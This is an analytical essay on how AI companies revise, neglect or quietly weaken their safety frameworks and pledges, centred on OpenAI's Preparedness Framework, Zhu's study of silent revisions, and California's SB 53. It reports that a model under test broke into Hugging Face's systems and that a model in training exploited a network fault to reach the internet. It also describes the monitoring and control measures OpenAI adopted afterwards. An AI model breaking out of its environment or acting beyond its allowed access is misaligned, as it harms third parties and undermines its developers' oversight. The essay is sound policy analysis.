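Some of the unlisted changes made the framework stricter. In 2023 a model counted as critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Under Version 2, a model meets the first test if it can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended critical systems, which it could do much sooner. OpenAI later used almost the same wording to explain why its model Astra had crossed the threshold.

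### Promises neglected first and deleted later

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, immediately noticed the change to fine-tuning. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall to see an update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

That remark could support the argument from revision. OpenAI put work into changing a document when nobody had demanded it, so the document presumably mattered to OpenAI. But this is weak evidence that the promise Adler was complaining about was binding, because OpenAI does not seem to have kept it.

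Adler discussed the 2023 text while it was still in force, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have promised to test task-specific versions, but that there was limited evidence it had followed through. One objection in the discussion was that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because users keep improving it. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either.

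AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, is blunter in its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It says OpenAI ignored its promises to test fine-tuned versions and to have independent audits, as well as a section about risks that nobody had yet identified. It calls the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest".

These are the judgements of two critics, and OpenAI could have run tests without publishing them. Unpublished tests seem fairly unlikely, though, because the company publishes its findings under the framework with each major model and had good reason to include any tests that showed it keeping its promise. It probably neglected the promise for most or all of the sixteen months that the framework's first version was in force.

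OpenAI showed later in 2025 that it could run such tests. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned them for misuse to see whether the model could reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made seventeen recommendations, though OpenAI had restricted the review to suggestions that it could carry out within fourteen working days. OpenAI ran these tests after dropping the general promise, in the one situation that version 2 gives as an example.

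An observer who knew only that OpenAI had revised the text, and who applied the argument from revision, would misread this history. OpenAI apparently ignored this promise with almost no consequences and then removed it anyway, probably because it was rewriting the whole document. Deleting one more sentence during a full rewrite takes no extra effort, so the deletion is very weak evidence of whether the promise was binding.

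The revision probably gave OpenAI little protection from criticism, though a cynic could still suspect that this was its purpose. Critics had begun to notice the missing tests, and OpenAI launched its o3 model the day after the revision. OpenAI said in the o3 system card that this was its first launch under version 2. The old text would have required it to test fine-tuned versions of o3, but it had already launched several models without such tests and had suffered little for it.

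A company can also delete a commitment and keep doing what it promised. After OpenAI removed its promise of outside access, it let METR review its tests of gpt-oss-120b, and in 2026 it said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before deployment.

### What the 2025 framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined how much version 2 obliges anyone to do. It used affordance theory, which describes the actions that an object makes easy or difficult. On its scale, an object can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. People cannot work around a demand or a refusal.

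They used this scale to compare the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then used it to classify what each clause about OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee leads these people to do.

They found that the framework demands evaluation in none of the 24 categories. It requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the other eighteen. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with what the old text called medium capabilities, because version 2 dropped that grade and attached no safeguards to it.

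Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, sets the resources for its work and can reject its advice. He can also make decisions without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board may reverse his decisions but is not required to review any.

Some of these results follow from the method. Coggins and colleagues remark that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. The count of 24 categories is also a little unfair, since it includes discrimination and misinformation, which OpenAI does not claim to address in this document. The finding about the chief executive does not depend on either choice, but it does not count against the revision, because the 2023 text already contained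 the sentence about the filibuster. The 2023 text also permitted OpenAI to deploy medium-risk models.

AI Lab Watch reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the reviewer objected that this standard would be right for any danger and so doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The threshold for biological weapons is also unclear about whether a model must help nearly all novices to meet it, or only one in ten thousand. Nor could the reviewer tell whether a model with High cyber capabilities always needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, or only if it can also act independently for long periods. This last ambiguity later caused a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Even so, the reviewer thought version 2 was clearly better than its predecessor, with a more sensible structure and,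 for the first time, serious attention to misaligned models used inside the company.

A text like this is hard to breach. Overriding the safety advice is not a breach if the chief executive is allowed to do it, and if safeguards need only be sufficient, the company can say that they were. The expected penalty is therefore low, and the company gains little by amending the text to avoid it. If it amends the text anyway, the reason is more likely to be clearer thinking, a routine update or publicity.

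The exact promises of 2023 were the exception because outsiders could check them. Anyone could have seen that an audit had not taken place, or that a system card contained no results for fine-tuned versions. By removing most of those promises, OpenAI made the framework harder to breach and any later revision less informative. When OpenAI amends a vague standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it had been following the old one.

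### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risk. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. The 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models at length but contains no Critical standard, so the update would have been the natural place for one.

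Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. On 18 August it went further. According to the Free Press Journal, it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for deployment. Its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, and a significant number of projects involving Astra or cyberattacks had to wait until they met a tougher standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes".

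On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it linked the term to its April 2025 framework. A model had therefore reached Critical before OpenAI published the update, contrary to the company's expectation. Missing an expectation is less serious than breaking a promise, but it left OpenAI without an agreed standard when it needed one.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule about halting depends on how one reads it. OpenAI had set stricter requirements before it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it stopped the work that did not meet them. The framework does not specify where OpenAI must publish a Critical standard, so a list of requirements in a blog post might be enough. But the framework calls for a halt to development, and OpenAI continued the work that met a standard it had only just written and nobody outside the company had approved.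 Outsiders also do not know when Astra first reached the threshold. Both readings are reasonable, so a breach would be very hard to prove.

OpenAI's 2023 framework includes a worked example almost identical to this situation. In the example, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are ready and, if it can find qualified auditors, has an independent audit confirm that the safeguards work before development continues. In 2026, OpenAI recognised the danger by testing a model it had already built, and said it would seek outside evaluations before deployment. Version 2 did not promise an audit before further development.

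The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different weakness. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Version 2 mentions monitoring a model's actions only as one of several possible safeguards, but OpenAI has since made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The new system examines every token, or fragment of text, that a model handles and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required, a figure unrelated to the 20 per cent that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

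### A rewrite without a new text

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company had concluded that a document dating largely from 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI denied that the change was only a response to the break-in and said it was part of a wider effort to tighten standards.

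OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November, though it lists an update to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The company has instead described its new practices in a series of posts.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which other safety-critical industries use to argue in detail, from evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration, offered some early guidelines, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It did not say whether that framework would be the rewritten Preparedness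 Framework.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account. It describes four kinds of protection, from training to public release: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary in the Chinese technology publication IT Home, adds that OpenAI no longer trains frontier models in environments connected to the live internet, and that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that staff must produce stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI admits will slow its releases.

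The post also disclosed that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. It did so after a model in training exploited a fault in the network's configuration on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet.

A description of current practice is useful, but it is weaker than a commitment. If OpenAI stopped requiring safety cases next month, critics could say it had changed its mind, but they would find it harder to say it had broken a rule. OpenAI has also announced that the existing framework is out of date, which gives it an excuse to depart from that text. The longer OpenAI takes to update the framework, the harder it becomes to hold the company to either the old text or the practice it now describes.

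In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, while calling the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI uses the new document to comply with California's law on frontier AI, so a legal duty to keep a framework up to date is unlikely to explain why it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

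### What a stricter revision can show

The argument from revision was designed for a company that wants to escape a promise. A company that makes its rules stricter isn't escaping anything, and it could have behaved more cautiously without changing a word. A stricter revision therefore can't be explained as preemptive cover for a breach, and it doesn't show that breaking the old promise would have hurt the company.

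Suppose that 70 per cent of companies tighten their rules after an embarrassing accident, whether or not the old rules were binding. Seeing a company do so would then be no evidence either way. If companies are more likely to tighten rules that failed to restrain them, tightening is slight evidence that the old rules were not binding. OpenAI's explanation that the old text no longer suited its models suggests that its old rules had failed in this way.

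OpenAI's announcement could reflect learning from experience, a wish for good publicity, or both. OpenAI acted after an incident and has admitted that it failed to monitor the model and that isolation alone could not contain it, but it also promised stricter rules prominently and soon after bad news. Its actions are better evidence of its motives than the announcement. After a two-week pause, OpenAI went another eleven days without training its best models, and it used a fifth more computing power for monitored work. That is a lot to give up for good press, so a real concern about safety probably explains much of what it did. Pressure from governments may explain some of it too.

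OpenAI introduced the monitoring and paused the training for eleven days in September, though no version of the Preparedness Framework required the pause. It has yet to write the rules that would require these practices. If the new framework includes them, it will formalize what OpenAI had already begun doing. Karnofsky described the reverse order at Anthropic, where staff built safeguards to meet a requirement that had already been published.

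The old framework may still have had some influence in August. OpenAI judged Astra against a threshold it had published sixteen months earlier and announced a finding that triggered restrictions. A company that regarded the threshold as meaningless could have kept quiet or declared the model just below it. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the break-in and might have been afraid to understate the danger. The finding also advertises how capable the model is. This evidence comes from how OpenAI applied the framework and would be just as strong if the company had never announced a rewrite.

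When the new version appears, readers will have to compare it with the old one line by line, because a document can be stricter overall and still drop something important. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI also promised "stronger requirements", the same day it removed the tests of fine-tuned versions and made outside evaluation optional.

OpenAI has meanwhile brought back outside checks through agreements separate from its framework. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that will give them deep access to its internal models and systems. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which it had accepted independent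 assessments of its safety controls. These commitments go beyond what version 2 required, and in some respects beyond the audits promised in 2023, but they do not appear in the framework itself.

OpenAI may find strict rules hard to keep if its competitors do not adopt them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in February to explain why it could no longer promise to pause alone. If the new framework makes such pauses compulsory and keeps the clause about competitors, OpenAI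 will be able to use that clause to relax the safeguards that trigger them.

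## Commitments ignored or changed without notice

The argument from revision assumes that a company that does not mean to keep a promise will ignore it, so a company that amends one must have felt bound. Cases where developers did not keep their promises can test this assumption. OpenAI apparently went sixteen months without keeping its promise to test fine-tuned models, then deleted the promise. In other cases a developer let a promise lapse without changing the text, or changed the text without telling anyone.

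### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI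 disbanded the team.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

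OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. OpenAI later denied the New Yorker's suggestion that it had kept its better hardware for profitable work. OpenAI never amended the 2023 pledge, which is still on its website.

OpenAI could have claimed it was keeping its word. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure roughly fits the last reading, though the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and the figure appears to be a share of what it had later. OpenAI had also promised the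 computing power to the problem, not only to the team, and the four years do not end until July 2027. But Murati's reported remark suggests management had no such schedule in mind. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

OpenAI ignored its pledge of computing power, but the pledge still mattered to the people it was meant to impress. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI's failure to honour it contributed to his public criticism of the company. An observer relying on the argument from revision would miss this and conclude that the pledge was empty. OpenAI also had a good reason not to amend the pledge. Keeping it could have cost more than a billion dollars, by the New Yorker's estimate, and withdrawing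 it would have made clear to the researchers it was helping to retain that they would not get the computing power. Ignoring it was less risky, because only insiders could see how much the team received. A company may therefore ignore a promise, rather than openly withdraw it, because people value the promise.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card) at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

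Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release, and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model was fully available. A longer report came out in late June.

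Google was in effect reinterpreting its promise, because its defence works only if releasing a preview does not count as releasing the model, even when the company is already promoting the preview as its best model. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers were not persuaded and accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company answered that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. That did not address the lawmakers' complaint, which was about the delay in publishing the results.

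Google eventually published both documents, so it kept its promise, but late. It is unclear whether the criticism made Google publish sooner, because the company had said since April that the longer report would come later.

Google also changed the card itself. In the April version, it wrote that it would publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". In its 9 May update, it replaced that sentence with a statement that it may update its model cards from time to time. Google may have decided to put such results in the cards, but nothing in the new paragraph indicates that it had promised separate reports.

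### xAI's framework arrives six months late

xAI was one of the sixteen companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the record of versions compiled by Zhu, it published a draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened, and another ten days later. The final version did not appear until 20 August.

xAI could say that it met the deadline, since the Seoul agreement was about publishing a framework and a draft is a published text. But a company that labels its policy a draft has not clearly agreed to follow it yet. OpenAI's first framework was also marked "Beta", although OpenAI treated it as in force. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other statement in which xAI explained how the final text differed from the draft, so its reply to anyone who had relied on the draft was silence.

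These three lapses show that companies sometimes neither keep a promise nor amend it. They cannot show how often this happens, because outsiders learn of a lapse only if an employee reveals it or someone notices that a document is missing. Changes to published frameworks are easier to count because both the old and new texts are usually still available.

### How to count a silent revision

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. The developers had described what changed in eight of these pairs, but not in the other four, which were all from xAI.

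For each commitment in the older text, he looked for the passage that replaced it and recorded whether the developer had kept, tightened, loosened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. He also searched the newer text for commitments that the older one lacked. He included promises of any strength, from what a developer "must" do to what it "may" do.

A change was material if it altered any of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "we will test" with "we may test" is material because it weakens the obligation, while replacing "test" with "evaluate" is not. For lists, Zhu also considered the wording: dropping biology is material if the developer promised tests in areas "including" cyberattacks and biology, but not if it mentioned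 biology only "for example".

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone, and put each material change into one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the reader would learn that the commitment, or the group it belongs to, had changed, but not how.
- **Silent:** the reader would not learn of the change at all.

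Microsoft only partly announced a change to its framework. The old version promised an explicit discussion every six months about how to improve the document, and the 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell from this that the schedule had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum number of discussions.

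On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent. On the lenient reading, it does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Meta made 81 material changes when it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with version 2 in April 2026. Zhu classed 27 as announced, 20 as partly announced and 34 as silent. The rate of unannounced change is 67 per cent (54 of 81) on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 42 per cent (34 of 81) on the lenient measure, which doesn't.

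### What developers leave out of their accounts

Across the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient reading. The strict rate was lowest for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, at 48 per cent, and highest for Microsoft's, at 86 per cent.

Developers loosened far more commitments than they tightened. Excluding new commitments, Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve pairs. Of these, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. He counted a commitment as weakened even if the developer had loosened it in one respect and tightened it in another, and without those mixed cases the figure is 70 per cent.

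The next table, calculated from Zhu's counts, covers the eight revisions with an account.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened, removed or moved | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Tightened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| New commitment | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

On the strict reading, developers were silent about 70 per cent of loosened commitments and 52 per cent of tightened ones. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers were about equally likely to omit a change entirely whether it loosened or tightened a commitment, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague about its direction if it weakened the commitment.

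Only 130 of the 252 changes that were silent on the strict reading loosened anything, so a silent change is not always a retreat. Of the 252, 94 were new commitments that the developer had not announced, and a company has little obvious reason to hide those on purpose.

Zhu considers two explanations for what changelogs leave out or describe vaguely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. People who write a changelog may likewise list the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain why developers omit so much, but not why they are vaguer about loosened commitments. Zhu thinks decoupling explains the vagueness better, since an organisation that keeps a policy for display will describe what it has added more readily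 than what it has weakened. He adds that the people writing the changelog may simply be enthusiastic about their new ideas. Deliberate concealment is probably not the main cause, since developers were no more likely to leave out loosened commitments altogether.

Longer accounts did not reliably disclose a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet on the strict reading it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to do better, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline shows every change, so Zhu excluded the five revisions that had one from his rates. He checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the two written summaries that came with it left out two of the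 five.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu's paper is a single-author preprint, and no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries himself and spot-checked the rest. Further runs by Claude models served as checks. Claude is a slightly awkward choice of coder because Anthropic makes it, and Anthropic's two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the headline rates.

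The models agreed closely about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less about whether a developer had announced a change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries, and their agreement with Zhu about announcements fell below the level usually thought necessary for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether the developer had announced a change fully or only partly.

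The lenient rate is the more fragile of the two. It was 53 per cent before Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, and fell to 30 per cent because he moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate barely moved, from 67 to 64 per cent, since it treats the two groups alike. The share of changes that loosened a commitment also stayed about the same, and remained at two-thirds or more when he left out any one developer. (The counts that he gives for each pair add up to 307 and not 306, which makes no difference to the percentage.)

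The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides a document. If a developer rewrites a section containing ten commitments and mentions only the section, he may count ten silent or partly announced changes. When he counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent. He had no comparable figures for other kinds of policy, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting revisions.

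Zhu's figures don't measure motive or conduct. A company that silently removed a commitment may have kept it until that day or ignored it from the start.

### Meta changes its framework loudly and quietly

Meta's April 2026 revision shows that a developer can be open about its most conspicuous change. In version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the heading for its response to a model that reached the "high" risk threshold was "Do not release". Version 2 changed this heading to "Deploy with mitigations", and Zhu found the change stated in exactly those terms in the changelog.

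The difference in substance is smaller than the headings suggest. The old text also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one lets it deploy such a model only if it has shown that its safeguards achieve this. For models that crossed the high threshold before safeguards, Meta must also have strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. But the commitment did loosen, because the default used to be not to release such a model and is now to deploy it with safeguards. The revision as a whole was not a retreat, since Meta loosened 11 commitments, tightened 13 and added 57.

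Meta had been less open a year earlier. In March 2025 it replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same version number, and published no account of the changes. Two of the edits were material. One narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that match but do not exceed the most capable existing ones. The other replaced "catastrophic outcome" with "threat scenario" as the trigger for a decision not to release a model.

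Someone who cited version 1.1 in April 2025 could have been quoting a text that Meta had already withdrawn. Zhu found nine replacements of this kind among the twelve developers, but most only corrected spelling, links or formatting, and Meta's was the only one with material changes. Meta may have meant its edits as corrections too, but they changed what it had promised, and readers could discover them only by comparing an archived copy with the new file.

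### Google DeepMind loses a number

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. A model would reach it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the model must have "been used" in this way and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

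Suppose progress is now 1.8 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. Under the old wording, a critic could say this was close to the example of a substantial acceleration, and the company would have to explain why it was not enough. Under the new wording, the two sides would first have to agree on which years count as "historical". If the company chose a recent period of already fast progress, the same pace might hardly look like an acceleration.

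Removing "2x" alone would be a doubtful case, because Google DeepMind could reply that the number was only an example, and Zhu's own rules treat an example introduced by "e.g." as illustrative. But the years 2020–2024 and the words "can or" were part of the definition. Without "can or", a model that could accelerate research but has not yet done so no longer meets the threshold. That may matter more than the missing number, since a capability threshold is meant to prompt safeguards before the harm occurs.

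Zhu classed this change as partly announced. In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models. On the strict reading, it silently loosened all 17 of the commitments it weakened in version 3.0 and all six in version 3.1. It clearly announced eight of the ten commitments it tightened in version 3.1. The numbers are small, but no other developer announced its tightened commitments so much more clearly than its loosened ones.

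### xAI gives no account of any revision

Zhu counted 88 material changes across xAI's four revisions, of which 43 loosened a commitment, 23 tightened one and 22 added one. He left them out of his silence rates because there was no account to compare them with. Counting them all as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64 to 71 per cent.

One of the commitments that xAI dropped was a threshold that anyone could have checked. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI could deploy a system only if the system gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026 it replaced this with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. The old limit was so lax that a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed, so there may have been good reasons to replace it. But xAI gave none,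 and outsiders cannot tell from the new wording which models would fail.

The lack of an explanation could mean that xAI regards the framework as a formality. But if xAI thought nobody would hold it to the text, it had little reason to rewrite it four times. It changed only one commitment in the second draft and nine in December 2025, which suggests that someone was reading and maintaining the document. Legal requirements may explain some of the later revisions, though probably not the second draft of February 2025.

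### Why outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening

Even with a complete list of changes, readers could not tell whether loosening a commitment was a mistake. Stelling and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the frameworks' lack of a clear risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation are expected to state one, but all twelve AI developers scored below 25 per cent on this. They tend to promise that risks will stay "acceptable" or that they will prevent "severe" harm, without defining those terms.

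Suppose a developer had said it would accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its models would help cause an attack killing a thousand people. If it later halved its testing, readers could ask it to show that the risk was still below that limit. If it could, the change would be an adaptation to better knowledge. If it had to raise the limit, the change would be a weakening, and everyone could see by how much. Without a stated limit, readers know only that the developer tests less, and can't tell whether it learnt that half the tests were redundant or decided to take more risk.

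Stelling and colleagues found two other habits that hide the same distinction. Developers often promise to "develop" safeguards later without specifying them, so there is nothing to compare the eventual safeguards with. They also reserve discretion over important decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" a pause. A developer can then become less cautious without changing the text of its commitments. Some of this vagueness is reasonable when the science is uncertain, but developers could already do better. One that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

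They conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own thinking than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. They score what the documents contain, and acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. Still, their finding limits what Zhu's can establish, because his method detects that a commitment has become weaker, and a weaker commitment may be the right one.

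### Do companies simply ignore empty promises?

The best support for this premise comes from developers that have not revised their frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA all provided for updates, but none had published a second version when Zhu assembled his collection in September 2026, at least eighteen months after their first. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework the lowest score, 8 per cent, and gave the highest to Anthropic's, which has gone through the most versions. This is roughly what one would expect if companies revise the policies they take seriously and forget the others. But one would also expect it if the five companies have no models near their thresholds, or wrote policies so vague that they never needed to change them.

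The premise fits less well with promises that companies are known to have broken. OpenAI ignored its pledge of computing power even though employees cared about it. It then ignored, rewrote and finally deleted parts of its Preparedness Framework that hardly anyone was enforcing. The kind of document may explain the difference. A pledge in a blog post has no second version, so a company that wants to amend it must separately announce its own failure. A safety framework is reviewed every year or so, and the drafters can remove a neglected promise among their other changes. Comparing revised frameworks with ignored pledges may therefore show more about how companies manage documents than about which promises bound them.

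Zhu's counts also weaken the premise that revising a promise in public has a downside for the company. A company can suffer bad publicity for loosening a commitment only if people notice. Developers loosened 187 commitments in revisions that came with an account, but clearly announced only 57 of those changes. To find the other 130, a reader had to compare the old and new texts, which few people do. Some critics did, as Steven Adler did with OpenAI's framework, but a company could reasonably expect most such changes to pass without comment.

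The argument from revision is therefore strongest for the 57 announced changes, though even some of those were single lines in a long changelog. A company that announces its retreat in a headline, as Anthropic did in February 2026, accepts consequences it could have avoided by ignoring the promise or burying the change.

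## Laws that require developers to publish their revisions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since 1 January 2026. The European Union and New York have adopted similar rules. All of these laws let developers amend their frameworks. A revision may therefore show that a company fears the law, but show little about how binding the promise itself was.

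### What California requires

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and how they update the framework. California does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards, so a developer can apparently satisfy the law by publishing and following a weak framework.

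The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has thirty days to publish the new text and a justification for the change. Zhu points out that the statute does not define that term.

The thirty days run from the modification, so a developer's public and internal texts can differ in the meantime. Suppose the company with the four-week testing promise amends its framework internally on 1 March, releases a model on 15 March after two weeks of testing, and publishes the amendment on 30 March. It has met the deadline, but on the day of the release its public text still promised four weeks. The state could argue that the company had to comply with the text it had published, and the company could answer that the amended text was already in force. The statute does not settle which is right. Anthropic's own promise to update the public text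 before a change takes effect is stricter.

Zhu's main objection is that California requires developers to explain why they changed a framework but not to list what they changed, which is what readers need. A company that loosened ten commitments could publish the new version with a page about keeping up with the science, and readers would have to find the ten changes themselves. He proposes that the law also require a list of changes.

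SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but it has no such exemption for a developer that fails to follow its framework.

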